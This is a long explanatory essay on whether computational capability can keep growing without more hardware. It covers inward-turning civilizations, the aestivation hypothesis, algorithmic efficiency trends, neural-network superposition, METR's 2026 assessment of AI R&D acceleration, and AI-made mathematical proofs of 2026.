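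Much of Ćirković's case is about motives. Natural selection favours species that fill every available niche and leave many descendants, and he thinks this explains much of the human urge to expand. A civilization of digital minds would no longer evolve that way, so most of its reasons to spread would disappear. It could also reshape a simulated world much more freely than a physical one. Expansion would also carry risks, such as wars over occupied systems and armed forces that a tyrant could turn against the civilization's own members.

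The death of its star would not force a city-state to move either. Fusion converts less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković estimates that the gravity of the star's remnant could provide at least ten times as much. An efficient civilization could live on this energy for an extremely long time.

Ćirković's argument about motives has a weakness, because a civilization doesn't need a biological urge to want more matter. He co-wrote one of the better replies, *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), which assumes that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. A civilization that values knowledge needs memory and processors to produce it, and one that values happiness needs them to run more happy minds.

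A city-state can also be enormous. By Ćirković's definition, an advanced civilization uses all the energy of its home planetary system. The Sun's output is about 20 trillion times the world's present energy use, so humanity could increase its energy use by that factor and still count as a city-state. A city-state might even import matter from nearby systems. His model therefore limits how far a civilization spreads much more than how much hardware it has.

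None of these four writers shows how to do without that hardware indefinitely. Wilczek, Cannell and Ćirković describe ways to get more out of ordinary matter and energy, and the known limits on memory, speed and heat apply to all of them. Their arguments could justify a long period of growth in a small space, but not growth beyond those limits. Smart's hypothesis might allow further growth if black holes made possible kinds of computing that known physics does not, but he has not shown that they do. A compact civilization is also easier for one disaster to destroy.

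### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilization could also get more computation out of the same matter by waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković propose that advanced civilizations may be aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season. A civilization that switched itself off wouldn't notice the delay. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit falls in proportion to temperature, and the radiation that fills space is still cooling. After about 1.4 × 10¹² years it will reach a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because the accelerating expansion produces a faint radiation of its own that never cools further. Today's temperature is about 2.7 kelvin, so a joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. Reversible computing would not remove the incentive to wait, because correcting errors still requires erasing bits.

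A factor of 10³⁰ is about 100 doublings, which would be a huge gain from a fixed amount of matter. But the gain comes only once, and it does not replace expansion. In the hypothesis, a civilization spreads over a large volume to secure raw materials before it goes to sleep. Sandberg and colleagues also mention that a colder place to dump heat already exists, at the edge of a very large black hole. A black hole with a billion times the Sun's mass would stay colder than the background radiation for another 520 billion years. This is a more modest use of black holes than the one Smart has in mind.

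Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilization would gain nothing by waiting now. They argue that the hypothesis wrongly treats the background radiation as the only place to put the entropy that a computer produces. What a computer really spends when it erases bits is negentropy, the difference between a system's entropy and the highest entropy it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the background. If a store of matter has entropy *S* and could have at most *S*_max, it can pay for

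(*S*_max − *S*) / ln 2

erasures, with entropy measured in units of Boltzmann's constant.

Suppose a civilization has a hot rock and a cold one. It can run an engine on the heat that flows between them, use the work to erase bits, and put the resulting entropy into the cold rock until both rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on the rocks and not on the temperature of space, so it loses nothing by starting today. The present universe is full of systems that are out of equilibrium with one another and can be used this way.

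Waiting starts to help only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature. Bennett and colleagues calculate how many bits it could then erase by letting heat flow from that matter into the colder background:

*N* = (*C* / (*k* ln 2)) × (*T*_R/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*_R/*T*)),

where *C* is the heat capacity of the matter, *T*_R its temperature, *T* the background temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant. If the background cools to a tenth of *T*_R, the last bracket equals 6.7. If it cools to a hundredth, the bracket equals about 94. Using up each small temperature difference as soon as it appears would yield almost nothing, because making the steps half as large doubles their number but cuts the gain from each to a quarter.

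Even at that stage, the civilization could gather more matter instead of waiting. It could build a large insulated container and trap some of the background radiation inside, creating a second reservoir at a different temperature from the first. It could then run an engine between the two while keeping control of the entropy, and repeat this for as long as it found more matter for containers, including matter with no usable energy left. A cooling universe therefore gives a civilization another reason to control as much matter as possible. The calculation leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe, and Bennett and colleagues warn that a limited supply of background photons could undermine both sides' conclusions.

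In Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson adds that a civilization can save negentropy by running its computers slowly, because each operation uses less when it has more time. This too favours extra hardware. If the negentropy used per operation is inversely proportional to the time allowed, ten machines running at a tenth of full speed can do the work of one full-speed machine with a tenth of the negentropy. Hanson also points out that a civilization would have to stay active to watch for attacks.

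### Evidence from the sky

Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* defines the Fermi paradox as the contrast between high estimates of the probability of extraterrestrial intelligence and the apparent lack of evidence for it. Ćirković reports that the median rocky planet in the Milky Way is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth. If civilizations are common, many have had plenty of time to spread, yet astronomers have found no sign of any.

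Inward growth would explain this, because civilizations that stay at home and waste little energy are hard to see. Ćirković compares them to a city with efficient street lamps. Light that escapes into the sky makes Earth visible from far away but wastes energy, so a more efficient city would look darker. A compact civilization would still give off some heat, though perhaps too little to notice.

The sky would also be silent if intelligence were rare. Scientific American describes a possible "great filter", a step that almost no form of life gets past. If it came early, such as at the origin of life or of multicellular organisms, humans may be alone in the Milky Way. If it comes later, most advanced civilizations eventually die out. In either case, the sky would be quiet even if every surviving civilization wanted to expand.

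A contributor to the discussion of Cannell's essay lists four possibilities, based on whether other civilizations exist and whether civilizations tend to expand or turn inward. The lack of any sign of other civilizations rules out only the case where they exist and expand, which the contributor takes as evidence for inward growth. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely other civilizations seemed beforehand. Suppose expansion and inward growth start out equally likely, and any expansion would be visible. If other civilizations had a 90% chance of existing, seeing no sign of them raises the probability of inward growth from 50% to 91%. If they had a 1% chance, the probability rises only to 50.3%.

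A civilization that had transformed a whole galaxy should be visible from other galaxies, but Ćirković wrote in 2008 that preliminary searches had found none. The visible universe has about 10¹¹ galaxies, and he thinks it would take a great leap of scepticism to suppose that humans are alone in all of them. But he allows that there may not have been enough time for a galaxy-transforming civilization to emerge, and he claims only weak support for the city-state model.

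Even if civilizations are common and most turn inward, one exception could fill the sky with visible activity. A Centauri Dreams reader objects to Wilczek that a civilization consists of individuals with their own priorities, and that one individual with self-copying probes could take over the galaxy in about a million years. If 1,000 civilizations each had an independent 99% chance of never producing such an individual, the chance that none did would be about 0.004%.

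The calculation assumes that civilizations choose independently, which defenders of inward growth can deny. In Smart's hypothesis, the same developmental process constrains all civilizations. Ćirković cites a suggestion that city-states could contain nearby empire-builders. But either mechanism would have to work almost perfectly for billions of years, and a city-state that policed its neighbours would need a presence far from home.

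A civilization could also stay at home without continuing to improve. It might stop expanding because more computation no longer brought it much benefit, as Vallstrom proposes. It would look the same from Earth as a civilization whose capability was still rising.

Smart makes a prediction that could help distinguish whether advanced civilizations grow inward or are just rare. He expects older civilizations in the inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone to have already left ordinary space, so planets with signs of life should be less common there than farther out. Astronomers could eventually look for that pattern, although more frequent supernovae near the galaxy's centre might also produce it.

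## The view that better methods can raise capability on fixed hardware

A machine can also become more capable without getting denser, colder or larger if someone finds a better way to use it. AI offers good evidence on how far this can go, because researchers measure how much computation AI systems need. A modern AI system is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the network does well on many examples. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. A training method that gets the same result with half as many FLOP has the same effect as doubling the available computation. Effective compute accounts for both hardware and methods by multiplying the hardware computation by the gain from better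 methods.

### An estimate of thirteen orders of magnitude

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill conclude that better software could probably raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, or 43 doublings. They describe the paper as a rough research note. All three work with Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

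They begin by comparing AI with a person. They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and project that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹ FLOP. The projection assumes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's computations were as useful as a human's, people would be learning with 100,000 times less computation, so software would have at least 5 orders of magnitude left to gain.

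Davidson and colleagues then estimate how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of their study material could be better. Brains also have to fit inside a body, and people have to share what they know through language. Evolution produced the brain's learning methods through blind search and probably missed better ones. They add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for these limits, which brings the total to between 9 and 17, with a midpoint of 13.

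A separate estimate for chips is based on operations per joule. Current designs could improve about 200-fold. The estimate assumes about ten erasures per operation, so Landauer's limit sets a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, roughly 6 orders of magnitude below that ceiling.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude available | Uses more energy? |
|---|---|---|
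| Better software | about 13 | No |
| Better chips | about 2 with current designs, 6 in all | No |
| More chips, powered by sunlight on Earth | about 5 | Yes |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | about 9 more | Yes |

If these figures are right, better software could increase effective compute nearly as much as building enough chips to use all the Sun's energy. A training run that now takes 10²⁹ FLOP would take 10¹⁶, and a graphics card performing 10¹³ operations per second could finish it in 17 minutes.

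That is hard to believe, and several of the inputs are guesses. The weakest is the range of 4 to 12. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, one of the two explains that the limits beyond the human brain came from asking various people to guess how large the gains would be and having others review the answers. He calls these limits especially speculative and accepts that the range should be much wider, which makes both very large and very small gains more likely.

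The figure of 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6 was a forecast made before OpenAI released the model, and it now looks high. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training in 2023 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites a figure of about 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models. At that pace, training would not reach 10²⁹ FLOP until about 2029. If GPT-6 took 10²⁷ FLOP, the first step of the estimate would shrink from 5 orders of magnitude to 3.

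### How much methods have improved so far

Past gains from better methods are easier to measure than the limits on future gains. Researchers usually hold performance fixed and measure how much less computation a newer method needs to reach it. By this measure, the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed had halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient over that period.

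Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and swapped out its modern components one at a time. Then they measured how much more computation the network needed to make up for each loss. For most components, it needed less than twice as much. With all the tested changes combined, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of them overlap.

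The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and found that the gap between them widened as the target became harder. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They then extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training computation for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from an LSTM to an early Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, DeepMind's 2022 rule that network size and the amount of training data should grow in equal proportion, added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

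A developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained only about 20-fold from better methods over a decade in which Moore's law would have made hardware 32 times better. Most of the 22,000-fold gain went to developers who were also buying much more hardware.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each input. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but over the same years it doesn't grow at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every size.

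The largest network in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on extending the curves a long way, and a small error in slope would change them considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data, and their study stops in 2023.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and links it to these models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning improved capability as much as a tenfold increase in computation during the main phase of training would have. But a reasoning model does more computing every time someone uses it, so part of the gain disappears if running time must stay the same.

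### Capability per parameter

A fixed memory limits the number of parameters a machine can hold, so capability per parameter is another useful measure. *Densing law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2025) defines a model's capability density as the estimated number of parameters a reference model would need to match it, divided by the number it actually has. Among openly available models, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months, which is roughly elevenfold a year.

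For the owner of a phone or a single server, rising capability density is real growth on fixed hardware, since next year's model does more in the same memory. But developers now train small models on far more data than before, and often teach them to imitate the answers of larger ones. Both take extra computation in someone else's data centre. Capability density does not show how much of the improvement comes from that computation and how much from better methods.

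### More features than neurons

A small network can do so much partly because of superposition, which lets it represent more features than it has neurons, the network's simple units. A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks, such as whether a text is in French. If each feature had its own neuron, 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 features.

A network can instead represent a feature as a pattern of activity across many neurons. The activity of *m* neurons is a list of *m* numbers, or a point in a space with *m* dimensions, and each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. To check for a feature, the network measures how far the point lies in the feature's direction. Only *m* directions can be exactly at right angles to one another. But many more can be nearly at right angles, and the number of directions whose overlap is at most ε can reach at least

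*N* ≈ e^(*m*ε²/4).

An overlap of 0 means two directions are at right angles, and 1 means they are the same. With 1,000 neurons and overlaps of up to 0.2, the formula gives 22,000 directions. Doubling the number of neurons squares the number of directions, to about 490 million.

The price is interference, because an active feature also registers slightly as every feature it overlaps with. No arrangement avoids this. Lloyd Welch proved in 1974 that for *n* directions in *m* dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

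√((*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))),

which approaches 1/√*m* when *n* is much larger than *m*. With 1,000 neurons, that is about 3%. If *k* features are active at once and their errors are random, they add up to about √(*k*/*m*). Ten active features give an error of 0.1, which a network can filter out by ignoring weak signals. A thousand give an error of 1, which is as large as the signal itself. Superposition therefore works only if few of the features are active at any one time.

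Elhage and colleagues (2022) observed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress a set of features into fewer neurons and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept only the most important ones. When the features were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had neurons, often in regular arrangements, such as a pentagon for five features in two dimensions.

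Superposition lets a network represent more features without increasing how much information it can hold at once. The exponential formula gives only the number of features, so it does not show that superposition could replace growth. If ten of 22,000 features are active, specifying which ten takes about 122 bits, while a thousand neurons that could only be on or off would already hold 1,000 bits.

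Computing with features is also harder than representing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, a network with *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features. Two neighbouring layers of *n* neurons each have *n*² connections between them, so this limit is close to the number of parameters. Doubling the neurons raises the limit slightly less than fourfold, whereas the formula for representing features implies that doubling would square the number that can be represented.

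Experiments on memory also suggest that networks can store a fixed amount of information per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the networks could only memorize it. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and raising the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits barely increased that figure. Since a 16-bit parameter cannot hold more than 16 bits, raw storage at that precision could improve by at most a factor of 4.4, or about two doublings. Capability density has been doubling several times a year, so most of that growth must come from better choices about what to store and how to use it.

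Limited storage is also a reason to doubt the higher estimates of what software could achieve. The podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026) describes the doubts that James Tillman, a Forethought research fellow, has about an estimate based on Chinchilla scaling. That rule implies that the human brain is far too large for the amount of data it learns from, and that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. A honeybee has about a million neurons and perhaps a billion connections. If each connection held 3.6 bits, the brain would store about 450 megabytes, which would limit what it could know however long it learned. Davidson and colleagues also give other reasons for expecting gains beyond the brain, so rejecting the Chinchilla argument would lower their estimate, but not to zero.

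### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The newest measurements come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff of the nonprofit, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They interviewed employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and the use of AI in research.

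EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks performance on tasks with checkable answers, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses give results between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

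The estimate depends on which models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. With models from all developers, METR gets only 1.4, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than others.

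METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it did not hold hardware fixed, and training compute could have kept growing at its old rate throughout. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it says it has no decisive evidence for this. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

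If METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If its growth doubles while training compute grows at the same rate as before, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research is faster, so Cotra estimates that the speedup is about tenfold. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as 12, but METR gave these little weight.

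More hardware for experiments could explain part of the same acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where research compute is the hardware on which researchers test their ideas. Ten times as much labour with the same hardware speeds up progress 3.5 times, while ten times as much of both speeds it up tenfold. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more hardware to match. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. It also means that some of what looks like better software is physical expansion in another part of the company.

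### Could software improve itself without new chips?

Better methods could go much further if AI systems discovered them. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI develops better AI, which then does the next round of research faster, with no additional chips. Whether such a loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, measures this with

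*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

In the simplest model, AI does all the research, and the amount of research done each month is proportional to the quality of the software. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and progress accelerates until it nears some limit. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows.

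The simplest model leaves out the hardware that research needs for testing ideas. With Tadepalli's exponents and a fixed amount of research compute, doubling the quality of the software multiplies research output by only 1.46. The loop then speeds up only if *r* is above about 1.8, instead of 1. Eth and Davidson recognize that experiments can require a lot of compute and that training a new system from scratch takes months, but they find possible workarounds for both. For example, better methods would reduce the compute that many experiments need. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

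Methods that work well only at large scale make *r* look higher than it would be on fixed hardware. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a new design saves only about 10% of the computation when researchers discover it, but becomes four times as efficient as the old design after training budgets have grown a thousandfold. Counting the whole fourfold gain as algorithmic progress would be a mistake if the hardware could no longer grow.

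Davidson replies that the error is small if companies measure progress often. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and a better one the next year with 3 × 10²⁵. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the better model, the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company can train a model with the new methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the true gain is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest, but Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

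His reply also leaves a practical problem. Researchers limited to fixed hardware can use every large-scale method that already exists, but they may have trouble finding new ones. A data centre that can perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a few months could test a thousand ideas at 10²⁴ each, or one idea at full scale. An invention that helps only at full scale might look useless in the small tests. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point, and add that some methods could make small models worse while improving large ones.

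The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that ideas are getting harder to find and that maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He also wrote in September that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is evidence of acceleration, at least at Anthropic, but a doubled pace does not show that the loop could continue without more hardware. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may do the same.

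Naam and Forethought disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Naam also expects AI to improve extremely quickly by the standards of other technologies. Slower progress could eventually reach the same limits, so the disagreement affects forecasts for the next few years more than estimates of how much fixed hardware could ever do.

### A better use of old resources

Better methods easily meet two of the four conditions for a new resource. They make new problems solvable on the same hardware, and people can build them. The case for them is weaker once the time and hardware they require elsewhere are counted. A reasoning model takes longer to answer, a small model's ability may depend on a large one, and every new method needs hardware for experiments. Some of these requirements arise only once, though. After one laboratory has found a better training method, everyone else can copy it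 with almost no effort.

Better methods do not meet the condition that the gain must keep growing. AI that does its own research would give a reason to expect further improvements, which a run of lucky discoveries does not. But a fixed memory can hold only a limited number of different programs, so the improvements must eventually stop, and Davidson and colleagues expect software progress to level off too. For a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps, even their 13 orders of magnitude of progress would raise the largest solvable *n* by only 43. Better methods therefore use time, memory and energy more efficiently, and there may be enough room for improvement to postpone the need for more hardware for a long time, but they do not provide endless growth on a fixed machine.

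## The view that computational resources remain to be discovered

Methods can't be improved forever on a fixed machine because they can use only its time, memory and energy. People who take the fourth view suspect that this list of resources is incomplete. If they are right, an effect that nobody has yet used might provide what now requires more hardware.

### The case that the list is incomplete

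The best evidence for this view is that the list of known computational resources has been incomplete before. Alan Turing described his idealized computer in 1936, about ten years after physicists had worked out the basic equations of quantum mechanics. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns helped found complexity theory in 1965 by counting the steps such a machine takes. None of them treated quantum states as something a computer could use. Physicists began to propose this around 1980, and in 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring large numbers in polynomial time, which no known method could do on an ordinary computer.

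Aaronson thinks the main ideas were arguably available by the 1960s. He suggests that many computer scientists saw speculative machines as a distraction from serious work, while many physicists thought complexity theory had nothing to do with nature. Leading conferences at first rejected some of the founding papers. If a resource could go unnoticed for decades in well-tested physics because so few people looked, other resources may still be undiscovered.

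Physics also has no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, so nobody can say for certain what a computer that exploited both could do. Freedman, Kitaev, Larsen and Wang studied a simplified family of theories with only two dimensions of space and found that they give exactly the power of an ordinary quantum computer. But John Preskill has pointed out that M-theory, a version of string theory, might allow a computer to quickly perform some operations that would take an ordinary quantum computer exponential time.

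Even an error in quantum theory could point to new computational resources. Some sceptics doubt that the theory will hold in the conditions a large quantum computer needs. Aaronson replies that most specific proposals for how it could be wrong imply more computing power, not less.

### Guessing, coin flips and powerful helpers

Theorists have tested several candidate resources on paper by adding them to an ordinary computer and working out what the computer could then do. A useful yardstick is PSPACE, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding who wins a game of *n* moves, where each move is a choice between two options. The computer can check one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, so it needs memory for only about *n* moves, but it may have to check 2ⁿ lines.

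Michael Rabin and Dana Scott introduced nondeterminism in 1959. A nondeterministic machine can guess, and it always guesses right if a right guess exists. It could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time by guessing a solution and checking it. Whether an ordinary machine could also solve them in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Walter Savitch answered the corresponding question about memory in 1970, when he proved that an ordinary machine needs at most about *s*² bits of memory to do anything a nondeterministic machine can do with *s* bits.

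The ordinary machine can check whether the guessing machine could get from configuration A to configuration B in 2^*k* steps by trying every possible halfway configuration M. For each M, it checks whether the guessing machine could get from A to M in half as many steps, then erases its working and reuses the same memory to check the half from M to B. It splits each half in the same way until only single steps remain. With 2^*s* possible configurations, this takes about *s* levels of halving, and each level stores one halfway configuration of *s* bits. To match a guessing machine with 10,000 bits of memory, the ordinary machine therefore needs about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. The method can take a long time, because the machine may have to try almost every configuration at every level.

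Randomness looked like a more practical resource. In 1977, Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen published a fast test for prime numbers that used random choices and had a small chance of error. At the time, nobody had a comparably fast test that worked without random choices. Random choices also seemed to save memory. In a maze with a million junctions, a walker who picks each turn at random will almost certainly visit every reachable junction within 10¹⁸ steps. The walker needs about 80 bits of memory, 20 for the current junction and 60 to count the steps. Without randomness, the obvious method is to mark every junction visited, which takes a million bits.

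Both advantages later disappeared. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test for primes that uses no randomness in 2002, and Omer Reingold showed in 2004 that a walker can explore any such maze without randomness, using only a fixed multiple of the memory. For randomized computing in general, the best simple guarantee was a 1995 result by Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou, which replaced *s* bits of memory and a coin with about *s*^1.5 bits and no coin. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that L = BPL, which closes the remaining gap. L is the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and BPL is the same class with coin flips allowed. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that the truth of L = BPL "was never in serious doubt", although a community of researchers had worked on proving it. A standard argument extends the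 result to larger memories. Replacing 10,000 bits and a coin used to take about a million bits, and now takes a fixed multiple of 10,000.

The proof assumes that the machine can reread its input any number of times. Randomness helps much more when a machine can read its data only once. To check whether two billion-bit files in a stream are identical, a machine without randomness has to store the whole first file. With randomness, it can pick a random 64-bit prime number, divide each file by it, and compare the remainders. This takes fewer than 200 bits of memory and misses a difference less than once in a billion tries. In this setting, randomness can replace hardware, but only for certain tasks.

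Another candidate was help from a more powerful machine. In 1985, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff asked what a weak computer, the verifier, could learn by questioning an all-powerful but untrustworthy one, the prover. Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, later proved that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that a verifier can settle this way in polynomial time. A verifier can therefore find out who wins the *n*-move game in a short conversation, without trusting the prover or checking 2ⁿ lines of play.

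The method turns the game into a polynomial, an expression built from sums and products. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at most at *d* points, so if the verifier tests a false claim at one random point out of *p*, the claim survives with probability at most *d*/*p*. With *d* = 100 and *p* = 10¹², that is one in ten billion. The prover must commit to further claims in each round, and the verifier will almost certainly detect a false claim by the end.

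Interaction made the verifier more powerful, but the prover still has to do the hard computation on its own hardware. An ordinary machine with polynomial memory could replace both of them by exploring every possible conversation between them. With two provers who can't communicate with each other, the verifier can check solutions to problems that no one expects to be in PSPACE. Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved in 2020 that if the two provers also share entangled quantum states, they can convince the verifier that a program will eventually halt. But the provers in such proofs may need unlimited computing power, so interaction fails the condition that a new resource must still offer an advantage after everything it requires is counted.

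An ordinary computer with polynomially more memory can do anything a computer can do with guessing, randomness or a single prover. It can also simulate a quantum computer if it has exponential time. Polynomial savings can still be large. A machine that guessed right every time might need only 10,000 bits of memory for a task that takes an ordinary computer 100 million, but nobody knows how to build one.

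### The AI-made proofs of 2026

L = BPL was one of many old problems that AI solved in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months. That is more than in 1992 through 2025 combined, and the previous record for a year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was doing more than refuting beliefs that had never been secure.

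The most common surprise was how soon the proofs came. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls that in January he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, to take another 10 to 20 years. It arrived in October. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) describes a dinner in November where someone asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, was still several years away. He advised against being sure of such things, and woke the next morning to news of the proof. The Riemann proof did not overturn what most mathematicians believed, and neither proof opened a new source of computing power.

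A few results did go against expectations. One proof shows that a quantum computer could carry out any operation on *n* quantum bits in polynomial time if it could consult the right table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. Aaronson and most of his colleagues had expected the opposite answer to this question, known as the unitary synthesis problem. He adds that the result might help with tasks such as decoding the radiation from a black hole if there were an efficient way to construct the table, but the proof does not give one.

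The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was an even bigger surprise. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether *n* yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. It held that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*. OpenAI refuted it on 26 October. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a method that takes 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. For large enough *n*, this is fewer than the 2^(n/2) steps of a quantum search.

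This is a lower growth rate on an ordinary computer, with no new resource. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm differs from trying every possible answer only on inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could hold an input of that size. So the algorithm makes no new problem solvable on any real machine.

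Other new algorithms have similar drawbacks. One computes the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in fewer than the *n* log *n* steps that had been the record since the 1960s. Based on Aaronson's rough figure for the improvement, and ignoring constant factors, it would save less than one step in a trillion on a signal of a trillion numbers. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October, but he expects their ideas to become useful once people understand them.

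These proofs make further surprises about known resources more likely, but they are weaker evidence that unknown resources exist. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced its 372 results after attempting about 4,000 problems, all of which people had already stated. Someone has to notice a new physical resource before anyone can state a problem about it, and then an experiment has to find the effect. AI may eventually help with both, but faster mathematics can also rule out possibilities sooner, as the proof of L = BPL did.

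### Infinitely precise numbers

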